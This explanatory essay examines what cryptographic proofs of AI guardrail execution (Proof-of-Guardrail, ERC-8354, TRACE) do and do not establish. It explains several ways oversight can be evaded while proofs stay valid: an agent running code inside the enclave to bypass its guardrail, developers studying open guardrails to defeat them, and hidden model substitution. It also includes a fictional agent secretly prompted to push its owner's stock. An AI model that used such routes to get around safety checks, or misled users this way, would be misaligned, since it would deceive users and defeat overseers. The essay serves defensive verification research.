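# What cryptographic proof of guardrail execution leaves unverified in AI agent safety

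## Proof that a safety check ran, and evidence that it works

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks by calling tools, such as those that search the web, send email, edit files or make payments. The term has no standard definition. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model either replies in text or calls a tool at each step, and the tool's output is added to the model's input for the next step.

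A guardrail is software that inspects an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls and blocks or flags those it classifies as unsafe. Some guardrails are language models, and others are ordinary code that applies fixed rules, such as requiring approval for refunds above $50. A guardrail's policy is the set of written rules it enforces.

Some developers can now attach a proof of execution to an agent's answer. This is cryptographic evidence that a particular program ran on particular data and gave a particular result. When the program is a guardrail, the proof shows that it ran, but not that it catches what it should.

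### Why a user cannot see the guardrail

People who run an agent on their own computer can read the guardrail's code and logs, but customers of someone else's agent see only its replies. If the developer advertised a guardrail but skipped it, misconfigured it or swapped in a weaker version, an ordinary reply would look the same. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026), which presents one system for proving that a guardrail ran, explains why the obvious remedies fall short. Publishing the whole agent would reveal the developer's private work, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model). An outside auditor helps only if every user trusts the same one, and agents that operate across many platforms have no such auditor.

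Commercial incentives make this worse. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a client who hires another company's shopping agent. The agent may favour its provider's products over better ones, and the client may be unable to inspect how it chooses.

### Proving that a program ran

A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed formula computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change gives a very different one. For the formulas in current use, nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. Anyone with a guardrail's published code can therefore compute its hash and use it to recognise an exact copy later.

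A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps one key private and signs data with it. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the data and that nobody has altered it since.

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a hardware-isolated area that shields running code from the rest of the machine. When an enclave loads a program, the platform computes a hash of it, called the measurement. An attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware or cloud platform, that contains the measurement and so identifies the code in the enclave. The program can also add its own data to the attestation. In the procedure that Jin and colleagues describe, it adds a hash of the user's request and the reply, which ties the attestation to that single reply. The user then checks that the signature traces back to the platform company, that the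 measurement matches the hash of the published code, and that the hash of the request and reply matches the messages on the screen.

The platform's attestation identifies the program it loaded. We can infer that the guardrail inspected a particular reply only because the published code sends every reply through the guardrail before adding the hash, so the proof depends heavily on someone reading that code.

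A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was done correctly without revealing anything else about its secret inputs, and it relies on mathematics rather than trusted hardware. A developer could in principle use one to prove that a published guardrail accepted a reply without disclosing the prompt behind it. A zkVM is a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) that produces a cryptographic proof that it ran a program correctly. Jin and colleagues describe the amount of computation zero-knowledge proofs need to establish properties of AI models as prohibitive compared with enclaves.

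### Proving that a program is right

A proof of execution can be valid even when the program is faulty. Engineers use formal verification to rule out faults in the program itself. It produces a machine-checked mathematical proof that the program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program should do. This proof covers all inputs, whereas testing tries only some.

*QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, uses the example of a program that decides whether a piece of text matches a pattern. The text "aaab" matches the pattern a\*b, which stands for any number of a's followed by a b. The specification is a few rules that define what counts as a match but not how to check for one. The program supplies that method. The engineer constructs a proof that the program agrees with the specification for every text and every pattern, usually with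 some automated help, and a small proof-checking program checks its steps.

But the rules themselves could be wrong. One remedy in the survey is to test them on cases where the answer is obvious, such as "ab", which should not match b\*. Another is to connect the program to a separately developed mathematical theory of such patterns. Both precautions are sensible, but neither can prove that the rules capture what the engineer intended, because a proof relates one precise statement to another, and an intention is not a precise statement.

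Running the program also relies on parts that the proof does not cover. Ringer and colleagues translate their verified function into OCaml, an ordinary programming language, so the translator, the OCaml compiler, the operating system and the processor must all work. These parts belong to the trusted computing base, which is everything outside the proof that must work correctly for its conclusion to hold. The verification boundary separates the code that proofs cover from the code that people trust without proof. Just outside it there is usually glue code, which is unverified code that connects a verified part to files, networks, hardware or other programs. Engineers can move the boundary outwards by verifying more code, but this takes a lot of work. The initial correctness proofs for one operating system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware, took around 20 person-years.

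### Three claims

Anyone who relies on an agent's guardrail for protection is relying on three separate claims:

1. The check ran.
2. The check meets its written specification.
3. Meeting that specification prevents the harm in the setting where the agent works.

Users ultimately care about adequacy, which is whether a check, in the setting where it is used, prevents the harm it is meant to prevent.

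Proof that a safety check ran does not establish that the check met its specification or achieved its purpose. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) gives the example of a password lock meant to keep unauthorised people out of a building. Suppose the lock also has a tamper-proof recorder, which proves that the password program ran every time somebody used the keypad. The program could still have a bug and accept an expired password, although its specification allows only valid ones. Now suppose somebody fixes the bug, so that the door opens for valid passwords and nothing else. In an office where staff keep their passwords to themselves, the lock does its job. In Easterbrook's other setting, a care home for the elderly, residents cannot remember their passwords and share them with one another. An unauthorised person can then get in with a valid password, even though the program ran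 and met its specification.

Guardrails often have no specification to meet. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks (standard test sets) for agent security and safety. They found that 61% gave no security or safety requirements and another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe" without defining "unsafe". This is indirect evidence about deployed guardrails, but developers tune their systems to benchmarks. The gap seems avoidable. In three benchmarks with explicit rules, the same researchers judged that ordinary code could enforce 74% of the requirements, nearly all of them with simple checks. A guardrail that is itself a language model asked to spot unsafe content is a harder case. An attestation can show that it ran, but without a precise definition of "unsafe", no one can prove that it works correctly, so confidence has to come from measuring how often the model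 is right.

### The specification, the world and the requirement

Software engineers were separating these claims long before AI agents existed. Requirements engineering is the part of their discipline that works out what a system is supposed to achieve, and Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave it an influential framework in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a page of definitions drawn from that paper, gives the three main terms. A requirement expresses what the customer wants to be true of the world because of the machine. Domain knowledge consists of relevant facts that hold without the machine or in spite of it. A specification also expresses a wish, but one that a programmer can implement directly. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, relates them in one line:

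E, S ⊢ R

E stands for the facts about the environment, S for the specification and R for the requirement, and ⊢ means that E and S together are enough to prove R. *Mixed-Variable Requirements Roadmaps* (2011) describes this relation as the widely accepted definition of the requirements problem, but uses K instead of E.

In Jackson's example, a lift car is required to stop at the floor. The control program has no direct access to the car's position. It can switch the motor and read a sensor at each floor, and S may mention only such shared events. Two facts about the environment relate these events to the car's position. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. So if S tells the program to switch off the motor when the sensor comes on, the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the equipment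 wears until the car travels 12 inches after the motor stops, the car will stop 3.75 inches above the floor, even though the program still meets S.

The claim that a check meets its specification is the claim that the program satisfies S. The claim about harm is that E is true in this deployment, that R follows from E and S, and that R describes the harm people actually want to avoid. No symbol represents the claim that the check ran, because Jackson's argument assumes a machine that is already installed and whose behaviour satisfies S. A user of a remote agent cannot assume that the machine is installed, and a proof of execution addresses this condition.

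For the refund rule, R is that no customer receives more than $50 back without a manager's approval, and S is that the guardrail blocks any call to the refund tool for more than $50 that lacks an approval record. S implies R only if E includes several facts: the agent has no other way to send money, the tool counts in dollars, only managers can create approval records, and nobody can collect two $40 refunds on one purchase. If the agent can also issue gift cards, the guardrail may run on every refund call and satisfy S each time, but a customer could still get back more than $50 without approval.

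False assumptions of this sort have had serious consequences outside AI. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* discusses an accident involving an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in the rain. The accident may have stemmed from an assumption in the braking logic that an aircraft's wheels turn if and only if it is moving along the runway, but on a wet runway an aircraft can slide without its wheels turning.

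Some requirements are also impossible for any guardrail to meet in a given setting. Jackson imagines a customer who wants a lift request cancelled if the passenger who made it gets out early. Conventional lift equipment cannot distinguish between passengers, so no program can meet this requirement without a change to the equipment. A guardrail has the same limitation when the harm depends on something that never appears in the agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls, such as whether the person typing owns the account.

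Ciliberto and colleagues apply this analysis to AI agents. In their design, an agent must supply a proof with each tool call that the call keeps to an agreed contract. They distinguish compliance (the system's records obey the contract), fidelity (the records remain a valid description of the world) and adequacy (any world that compliant records validly describe is safe). Their "adequacy" is narrower than the sense defined above, which also requires fidelity. Their work also shows that part of the claim about harm can be proved. In their payment ledger, actual spending never exceeds the recorded reservations and the reservations never exceed the budget, so it follows by arithmetic that spending stays within the budget. This proof still depends on the records matching the real payments. Ciliberto and colleagues also acknowledge that the parties must separately establish that the formal definition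 of "safe" expresses the protection they intended.

### Correct relative to a model

The computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith argued in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) that a remainder of this kind is unavoidable. The paper begins with a false alarm on October 5, 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated a large Soviet missile attack. The station's radar signals had reflected off the rising moon, a possibility its designers had not foreseen.

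Smith thought a correctness proof would not have prevented this. Designers base both the program and the specification on a model, a simplified picture of the world that has to leave most things out. A correctness proof establishes that the program and the specification agree. If the model omits the moon, both will omit it too, and the proof will still go through. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this result "relative consistency" and stop using the word "correctness".

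Even in arithmetic, it is easy to leave a requirement out of a specification. Smith gives the example of a program that factors a number C, which is specified to produce A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, a program that provably meets this specification may return 1 and 14. If its author adds that neither factor may be 1, the program may return −1 and −14. The proof is valid in both cases, but the author wanted 2 and 7.

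Part of Smith's case is out of date. In 1985, verification could handle programs of several hundred lines, while Ringer and colleagues report that by 2014 the specifications and proofs for a single operating system kernel ran to 480,000 lines. That progress is in showing that a program matches its specification. Smith also complained that there was no theory of how models fit the world, and larger proofs do not supply one. Jackson was more hopeful and thought that choosing basic terms carefully could give a "sufficiently faithful approximation" to reality. These views are compatible because an approximation can be good enough to use without being guaranteed.

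Smith advised looking at experience. Programs usually gain acceptance because they have worked reliably for some time where people use them, and a proof is at best added insurance. Smith did not accept simulation as a substitute, because its builders construct the simulated world from the same kind of model. A guardrail's score on a test set has much the same limitation. The people who compiled the test relied on their own picture of what users and attackers do, so the score supports a claim of adequacy only as far as the agent's real setting resembles that picture.

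## The Proof-of-Guardrail system for AI agents

Proof-of-Guardrail attaches an attestation to an agent's reply so that users can confirm that a particular open-source guardrail ran when the agent produced the reply. Jin and colleagues at Sahara AI, an AI-agent infrastructure company, and the University of Southern California released it in March 2026. They later presented the paper at a workshop at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

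On the project's website, Jin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a fictional investment assistant, ALICE Finance Copilot. Its publisher, the ALICE company, advertises fact-checked and unbiased answers, but it has switched off the fact-checking guardrail. It also uses a private system prompt to instruct the agent to encourage people to buy ALICE stock, exaggerating if necessary. When a user asks whether to invest, the agent enthusiastically says yes, and the user cannot see why.

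The system is meant to expose this kind of false claim without revealing the rest of the agent. It is not designed to hide the conversation from the developer, who usually handles the messages anyway, so the use of an enclave does not mean that a user's chat is confidential.

### From the wrapper program to the signed document

Call the user's request x, the private agent A, the guardrail g and the reply r. The developer claims that r = g(x, A), which means that g moderates the agent's intermediate steps as well as its final answer. Jin and colleagues let the user check this claim in six steps:

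1. The developer puts g and its settings inside a wrapper program, f, and publishes the source code of f. The agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls all pass through f.
2. The developer loads f into an enclave, and the platform computes its measurement, m.
3. The developer then loads A into the enclave as a secret input to f.
4. When a request x arrives, f runs the agent under the guardrail and obtains the reply r.
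5. f computes d = Hash(x, r) and asks the platform for an attestation. The platform puts m and d into a document and signs it with a key that the developer cannot use.
6. The user receives r together with the signed document.

The value d is called a commitment, because nobody can swap in a different request or reply afterwards without changing the hash.

The order of steps 2 and 3 lets the agent stay private. The platform measures f before A arrives, so the measurement m reveals nothing about A and doesn't change when the developer rewrites the system prompt. This also means that the proof covers no part of A. In the ALICE example, the company could keep its prompt about promoting the stock and still produce valid proofs, provided the fact-checking guardrail ran on the answers. Whether the user is protected depends on what the guardrail checks. A fact-checker may stop an invented profit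 forecast, but there is no obvious reason it would block a reply that mentions only true and flattering facts.

The user can then check the signature, the measurement and the commitment without contacting the developer. A valid signature rules out a forged document, a matching measurement rules out a different program, and a matching commitment rules out a proof reused from another exchange.

### The working version

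Jin and colleagues built the system around OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use a wide range of tools and talk to people on messaging platforms. The language model was OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and the enclave was an AWS Nitro Enclave, a locked-down virtual machine on Amazon's cloud service.

In this version, f is a complete enclave image that contains the guardrail along with a small Linux kernel, the software libraries that OpenClaw needs and a startup script. The script isolates the enclave from the network except for a few controlled channels. It also starts a local server that OpenClaw must use to reach any language model. The guardrail runs in that server, where it can inspect what goes to the model and what comes back, including the tool calls that the model requests.

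The measured program can also add public instructions to the developer's private ones. In the project's repaired version of the ALICE assistant, f inserts an instruction to give balanced information and recommend a licensed adviser. The attestation then establishes that the model received this instruction but cannot establish that the model followed it, especially if the private prompt conflicts with it.

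The researchers tested verification by changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation document in 100 trials, and the reply shown to the user in 100 trials. Verification correctly failed every time. Hashes and signatures are designed to detect this kind of tampering, so the result is good evidence that the researchers connected the parts correctly. The trials did not test whether an agent could get around the guardrail while f remains unchanged.

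Running inside the enclave made everything slower, mainly because of encryption and the extra network steps. The researchers timed two guardrails, Llama Guard 3 and Loki. Llama Guard 3, a language model from Meta, classifies requests and replies as safe or unsafe. Loki, a fact-checking tool, picks out the claims in a reply and searches the web for evidence about them.

| Step | Without enclave | With enclave | Increase |
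|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 29.7% |
| Writing the reply (safety test) | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 27.8% |
| Writing the reply (factuality test) | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 24.8% |

Creating an attestation added about 100 ms, and checking one took about 5 ms. The percentages are rough because times varied a lot between requests. For Llama Guard 3, the standard deviation was over 200 ms in both settings, more than the difference between them. Still, an extra second is tolerable in a chat. The fact-checker is a bigger obstacle because it takes 16 seconds even without an enclave.

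Cost rose far more than delay. The researchers ran the enclave on a machine that cost $0.192 an hour, about 18 times as much as the small ordinary cloud machine they compared it with, which cost $0.0104. Over a 30-day month of continuous running, that is roughly $138 instead of $7.50. The enclave needs a larger machine because it has to hold the whole guardrail system in memory. This is a small sum for a business, but it could put off hobbyists, and the researchers expect many future agents to come from small developers.

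### How often the guardrail was right

The researchers also tested Llama Guard 3 on examples from ToxicChat, a public collection of conversations between people and a chatbot. For unsafe content, its precision was 0.59, meaning that 59% of the items it flagged were unsafe, and its recall was 0.54, meaning that it flagged 54% of the unsafe items.

Suppose the agent handles 100 unsafe items. At a recall of 0.54, the guardrail flags 54 and lets 46 through. All 46 can carry a valid proof, because the guardrail ran and both the measurement and the commitment match. The guardrail also flags about 37 safe items, since only 59% of its flags are correct.

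The number of false alarms a real user would see depends on how common unsafe content is. The precision and recall figures for safe and unsafe content imply that a little over a fifth of the items in this test were unsafe. *ToxicChat* (2023) gives a rate of 7.22% for the whole collection, which was meant to reflect the true frequency in real conversations. At that rate, 100 unsafe items would arrive alongside nearly 1,300 safe ones. If the guardrail's error rates stayed the same, it would miss 46 of the unsafe items and flag about 140 of the safe ones, so fewer than three in ten of its flags would be correct.

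This weak result does not seem to be peculiar to the experiment. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), a comparison of many guardrail models, gives Llama Guard 3 an F1 score of 53.8 out of 100 on ToxicChat, close to the 0.56 out of 1 that Jin and colleagues found. F1 combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. In a November 2026 comparison, *Exstill* (2026) reports higher scores for some other guardrails, with 83.1 for Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B and 74.0 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. It reports only 50.9 for Llama Guard 4, the successor to the model in the experiment, although Llama Guard 4 has three times as many parameters as the Qwen model.

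A developer could put any of these models behind the same wrapper, and the proofs would be equally valid. But the proof makes the scores more useful, because without it, a user who looks up a guardrail's accuracy has no assurance that the agent uses that guardrail at all. Settings also affect the scores. In the *OpenGuardrails* comparison, the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scores 69.5 in its strict mode and 82.8 in its loose mode. Proof-of-Guardrail covers the settings too, because they are part of f and any change to them changes m.

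Even a high score on ToxicChat would be limited evidence about an agent. The dataset contains conversations between people and a chatbot from March and April 2023, and its labels cover only the first exchange in each. An agent may also send money or delete files, and *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) cites research showing that a model's refusals in text are a poor guide to whether its tool calls are safe. The 0.54 is therefore little help in judging whether Llama Guard 3 would stop a harmful file deletion.

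### What the user still has to trust

The user relies on the cloud provider, AWS, to measure the image correctly and protect the signing key. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), a review by the security firm Trail of Bits, stresses that AWS owns both the key and the machines, so anyone relying on an attestation must trust AWS completely. With Intel's SGX enclaves, Intel holds the key and a different company can run the machines, which divides the trust. Jin and colleagues reply, in effect, that the agent already runs on the provider's machines, so their design avoids making the user trust an outside auditor as well. That is a reasonable trade for a user who knows of Amazon but knows nothing about the developer. It also assumes that the attestation hardware is sound, and researchers have found weaknesses in such hardware.

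A measurement identifies an image, not the source code that people read. The project's instructions let users either take the expected measurement from an image the developer has released or rebuild the image from source and compute the measurement themselves. If they use the developer's image, a match shows only that the enclave is running what the developer released. Someone still has to confirm that this image was built from the published code.

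When Trail of Bits compared the ready-made startup files on an AWS machine with versions built from AWS's published code, the hashes did not match. Harmless differences in how people build software can change a hash, so the mismatch was not a sign of tampering. But the reviewers concluded that a user would have to investigate the differences or trust the ready-made files.

AWS's documentation, *Cryptographic attestation*, lists separate hashes for the whole image (PCR0), the kernel and startup files (PCR1) and the applications (PCR2). The project's instructions tell users to check PCR2 because it covers the guardrail, but PCR2 doesn't cover the kernel on which the guardrail runs. Trail of Bits recommends checking all three hashes.

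The agent runs inside the same enclave as the guardrail, but the platform has not measured the agent. If a flaw in the wrapper f lets the agent run arbitrary commands there, the agent may be able to bypass the guardrail without changing the measurement m. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest limiting the developer's private part to prompts and other text that cannot execute. In *ClawGuard*, a blog post announcing the software, Jin calls it a research prototype, says its assurance depends on no arbitrary commands running inside the enclave, and lists stronger limits on execution as future work. That condition is hard to meet for OpenClaw, which people use because it can run tools.

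The remote models are probably the largest gap in the version that the researchers tested. Llama Guard 3 ran outside the enclave. The wrapper sent each item to it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to companies hosting AI models, and then acted on the answer. The measurement therefore covers the code that called Llama Guard 3, but not the model that replied. GPT-5.1 and the web searches that Loki depends on were also outside the enclave. Jin and colleagues state that they used outside services and leave users to decide whether to trust those services.

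OpenRouter's documentation shows how much this can leave unverified. By default, the service chooses among the companies hosting a model, partly at random, and these hosts may run it at different numerical precisions. Lower precision saves memory but can make the model's answers worse. Callers can restrict requests to particular hosts or precisions, but they still have to trust what the host says it runs.

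Users cannot easily tell from the answers whether a host has substituted a different model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish text written by full-precision models from text written by lower-precision copies. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Detection has improved since then. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tests whether a host secretly answers some requests with a cheaper model. When a host did this for 10% of requests, the test caught it from 200 responses at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But the test works on batches and cannot show whether any single response came from the cheaper model. It also needs text to analyse, and a guardrail's verdict may be only the word "safe".

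A user who receives one reply with one valid proof cannot tell which model judged the reply. None of this is evidence that a host gave the researchers the wrong model, and their accuracy figures are close to the published ones, which is mildly reassuring.

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a later design that closes this gap by running the models inside enclaves that extend to the graphics processor. The design is a test environment in which regulators can monitor an agent. One of the models is a judge that decides whether the agent's disclosures comply with rules such as the EU's data protection law, and regulators can check the judge's hash to confirm which model gave the verdict. Producing the evidence added less than 1% to the computation. Duddu and colleagues say they measured the judge's accuracy but did not prove it, and they suggest that regulators test the judge on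 their own examples.

### Proofs on request in a chat

The researchers also put an agent on the messaging platform Telegram, where people can ask it to attest to an answer. This version gives a weaker guarantee than the six steps above.

The commitment leaves out the user's request, so d covers only the reply. This hardly matters for a long, specific answer, but it could matter a great deal for a short one, because the proof for "Yes, that is safe" would be equally valid whichever question came before it. The user can see what they asked but cannot prove, even to themselves, that the attested reply answered that question.

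The agent also decides when to present an attestation. It may offer one unprompted when a question seems important, and users can ask for one, but the model must choose to make the tool call that creates it. Valid proofs therefore support claims about the replies that carry them, but do not show that the guardrail ran on other replies.

The model also writes the reply twice, once for the attestation tool and once for the user, and the two texts can differ. In a conversation printed in the paper, someone asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new cryptocurrency token. The visible answer begins "No. You should not put the entire $20,000", while the attested text begins "No. Do not put the whole". The advice appears to be the same, and the design sends both versions through the guardrail, but a user who hashed the visible answer would get a mismatch. The project instructs users to hash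 the copy of the reply that comes with the attestation, so a careful user also has to compare that copy with the reply on the screen.

These weaknesses are specific to the demonstration, since the main protocol includes the request and creates a fresh attestation for each one. "Proof of guardrail" can therefore refer to different guarantees in two versions of the same project.

### The case for using it anyway

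Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising their system as proof of safety. They note that the guardrail can make ordinary errors and that, because it has to be open-source, a malicious developer can study it and find ways to defeat it while still producing valid proofs.

They propose that users accept proofs only for guardrails and wrappers that count as best practice. They want a community of researchers to decide what qualifies, using shared benchmarks, deliberate attempts to break the guardrails, and maintained test suites. They expect most casual users to rely on the community's judgment, since few will evaluate a guardrail from its code.

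This division of labour seems right, but it leaves the hard question to the community, which would have to agree on what a guardrail is for before it could rank the candidates. The best guardrail for a chatbot may be a poor one for an agent that handles refunds. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* cites Proof-of-Guardrail as a way of verifying execution. It adds that evaluators should also ask whether a rule belongs where it has been placed in the system, because a badly placed rule is a design failure even when it executes correctly.

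Jin and colleagues justify the system mainly by its value to honest developers. They expect AI-assisted programming to produce many public agents from little-known developers, some of them malicious. Users currently can't distinguish an honest newcomer who runs a good guardrail from a dishonest one who only claims to. A proof would help the honest developer stand out and let users compare agents by the guardrails they actually run. The paper contrasts the system with attestable audits, which prove that a model has passed a set of tests, and argues that developers can adopt an already tested guardrail without repeating a full audit.

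In the company post *Every AI Company Says Their Agents Are Safe*, Sahara AI makes the stronger claim that the system eliminates the easiest and most common ways for safety to break down in production, which it lists as skipping a guardrail, weakening it and inventing it. The post gives no data on how common they are. The claim holds for replies that carry a proof and for guardrail code that runs inside the enclave, subject to the trust assumptions above, but not for a guardrail model that another company hosts.

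Sahara AI makes a stronger argument when it says that the remaining problem is easier for outsiders to work on. Researchers cannot test a guardrail that a developer keeps secret or may not be running. If a proof identifies the guardrail and the guardrail's code is public, they can measure how often it fails, publish the result and propose fixes. For example, a user who knows that Llama Guard 3 checked a reply can find out that it missed 46% of the unsafe items in a test.

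## ERC-8354 and TRACE, two proposals for proving that an agent followed a policy

Proof-of-Guardrail requires developers to publish their guardrails. Some operators would rather keep their rules secret, because people who know a rule can plan how to evade it. ERC-8354 is a draft standard for proving that an agent's action passed a secret policy. TRACE is a format for signed records of how an agent ran and which policy applied to it.

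### Checking an action against secret rules

Ethereum is a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together without a central owner. It runs programs, called smart contracts, that can hold and send money. An ERC is a proposed standard for applications on Ethereum. *ERC-8354* (Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad, 2026), a draft from July, compares the problem it addresses to a corporate expense card. The card network applies its fraud rules to every purchase and changes them without asking anyone to sign again. It hides the rules from cardholders and merchants because "a published fraud rule is a published evasion guide".

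An operator who wants to screen agents this way has two obvious options, and Fatonie and colleagues reject both. Putting the rules on the blockchain would reveal them to the people they should stop. A private service that simply signs the word "allowed" gives no evidence that it applied any rules at all. Their alternative works as follows:

1. The operator computes a hash of its ruleset and records the hash in a public registry. This commits the operator to those rules without revealing them.
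2. Before the agent acts, the operator's policy engine, which runs outside the blockchain, receives the proposed action.
3. The engine runs an interpreter, a fixed program that reads the secret rules and works out whether they allow the action.
4. The engine produces a zero-knowledge proof that the rules match the registered hash and that the interpreter reached this verdict on this action.
5. A smart contract checks the proof and lets the action go ahead only if the proof is valid and the verdict is "allow".

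The proof hides the rules but not the action, which anyone can see once it happens on the public blockchain.

Each verdict is valid for a single action. It identifies the agent, the operator and the state of the registry that holds the hash of the rules. It also contains a hash of the action, which covers the recipient, the amount, any attached instructions and a serial number. The smart contract recomputes this hash from the action it is about to carry out, so a verdict for a $40 refund cannot be used for a $400 refund.

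The verdict also specifies the only account that may use it. Transactions wait in a public queue before Ethereum processes them, and without this restriction anyone watching the queue could copy a valid verdict and use it first. The verdict expires at a set time, and a single-use code prevents it from being used twice.

The link between a verdict and an agent can be weak, because the operator can choose not to name a registry of agent identities. Without one, the smart contract does not check that the agent exists, so a valid verdict can carry an identity number that nobody ever issued.

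The fixed interpreter makes the design practical because a rule change only changes the registered hash. If the operator instead built each policy into its own proving program, every rule change would require a new verification key on every blockchain where the agent operates. However, proofs are slower with the interpreter, because a general interpreter does more work than a program written for one policy.

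The software is at an early stage. The draft includes working code, but the smart contract's main test suite uses a stand-in for the proof checker. These tests can show that the contract rejects an expired or reused verdict, but not that the proofs are sound.

### An "integrity property only"

Fatonie and colleagues write that "A Verdict is an integrity property only". It shows that the interpreter evaluated the action under the committed rules and returned "allow". It is not evidence that those rules are correct, fair or free of malice, and the draft forbids implementers from treating it as evidence of safety. An operator could commit to a ruleset that allows everything, and all the operator's proofs would still verify.

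The interpreter may also misapply good rules. Suppose the ruleset blocks refunds above $50 without a manager's approval, but a bug makes the interpreter skip that rule. It would allow a $400 refund without approval every time, and every proof would be valid, because the proof shows only that the interpreter ran as written. Someone checking the proofs could not distinguish this interpreter from a correct one.

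Fatonie and colleagues suggest that operators publish a permanent, signed record of where the interpreter came from and how it was reviewed. They add that such a record can be false, but it would at least show who made the false claim. The operator can also replace the interpreter later, either to fix a bug or to quietly change what every future verdict means. Fatonie and colleagues advise users to watch for replacements and to treat an unannounced one as if the operator had withdrawn the policy.

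Another gap is that the smart contract may accept an outdated ruleset for a set period, because copies of the registry on other blockchains lag behind the original. In the draft's tests this period is one hour, so an agent could still use a dangerous permission for up to an hour after the operator removed it. The operator can avoid the delay by revoking its whole policy domain, but this stops every agent that depends on that domain.

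### What secrecy costs

An agent that receives a refusal cannot see the rule behind it, so it cannot tell whether the operator correctly applied a harsh rule or misapplied a fair one. Fatonie and colleagues accept this as an inherent drawback of the design. The public has the same difficulty with approvals. Researchers cannot read the rules or compare them with another operator's, so the shared benchmarks that Jin and colleagues propose for public guardrails would be hard to apply.

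As a partial remedy, the draft lets an operator privately give its ruleset to an auditor, who hashes it and compares the result with the registered hash. If the hashes match, the auditor knows that these were the rules behind the verdicts and can judge whether the rules are any good.

ERC-8354 forbids the registry's normal practice of mixing a secret key into each entry, because an auditor could then hold the right rules and still be unable to confirm the match. Without the key, anyone who guesses a short, predictable ruleset can confirm the guess by hashing it, so operators must add random data to such rulesets before hashing them. The registry must also keep every old version, because if an operator overwrote one, the old proofs would still verify but nobody could establish which rules they referred to.

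The cryptography doesn't make operators disclose anything. Fatonie and colleagues encourage operators to publish who can demand the rules, on what grounds and how quickly, and they call an operator that will show its rules to nobody "an unaccountable oracle with extra steps". Relying on this kind of disclosure also brings back the trusted auditor that Proof-of-Guardrail was meant to avoid. That seems acceptable for a bank whose regulator can demand the rules, but it does little for a stranger who meets an unknown developer's agent online.

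### One TRACE record, field by field

TRACE stands for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence. OPAQUE, a company that sells enclave-based computing, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and introduced it in June 2026. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced in August that it would take over TRACE's governance. The foundation counted nearly 135,000 downloads of the software in 10 weeks. Automated systems account for many downloads of this kind, so it is unclear how many organisations rely on TRACE's records.

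The package page for AgenTrust's *TRACE* shows a sample record for an agent that processes payments. The table lists each field and what it establishes if the signature is valid and the hardware is sound.

| Field | Contents in the sample | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| eat_profile | TRACE version 0.1 | How to read the record |
| iat | A timestamp | When the issuer's clock says it made the record |
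| subject | The payments agent's ID | Which agent the record is about |
| model | Provider, name, version and hash of the weights | Which model the issuer recorded |
| runtime | Type of enclave and measurement | Which code the hardware loaded |
| policy | Hash, version and enforcement mode | Which rules applied, and whether the software was set to block violations |
| data_class | "confidential" | How somebody classified the data |
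| tool_transcript | Hash of the log, and a count of three calls | That nobody has changed the log since |
| build_provenance | Build service, security level and hash | Where the software was built |
| appraisal | "affirming", with the verifier's address | That a named verifier accepted the evidence under its own criteria |
| transparency | Link to a public registry | Where others can look for the record's entry |
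| cnf | A public key | Which key to use when checking the signature |

The build_provenance field helps with a problem that Proof-of-Guardrail leaves to its users, which is connecting a measurement to published source code.

AgenTrust describes each field as independently verifiable, but how much a reader can verify depends on the field. A reader can compare a measurement with a published value, but cannot tell from the record alone whether "confidential" was the right label for the data. The model field is also uncertain when another company hosts the model. The sample names Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose weights are not public, so an operator calling it over the internet would have to rely on Anthropic for the hash.

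The sample's timestamp decodes to June 23, 2025, a year before the date in its registry link. This is presumably a mistake in a made-up example, but a signature would only protect a wrong timestamp from later changes, not correct it.

The policy field needs the most careful reading because it contains only a hash, which does not show whether the policy is strict or permits everything. To judge the policy, a reader has to obtain the file, confirm that its hash matches and work out what the rules would do in practice. Siddique (2026) concedes in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, as OPAQUE's chief platform officer does, that an attestation does not prove that the policy is the right one.

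### How the record gets made

TRACE's reference implementation is a gateway called cMCP that works with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* explains that the agent sends its tool calls to the gateway instead of directly to the tools. The gateway checks each call against the policy, then allows it, blocks it or removes part of it. It adds the call and the decision to a log that links entries with hashes, so any later change to an entry would be detectable. At the end of the session, the gateway signs a TRACE record.

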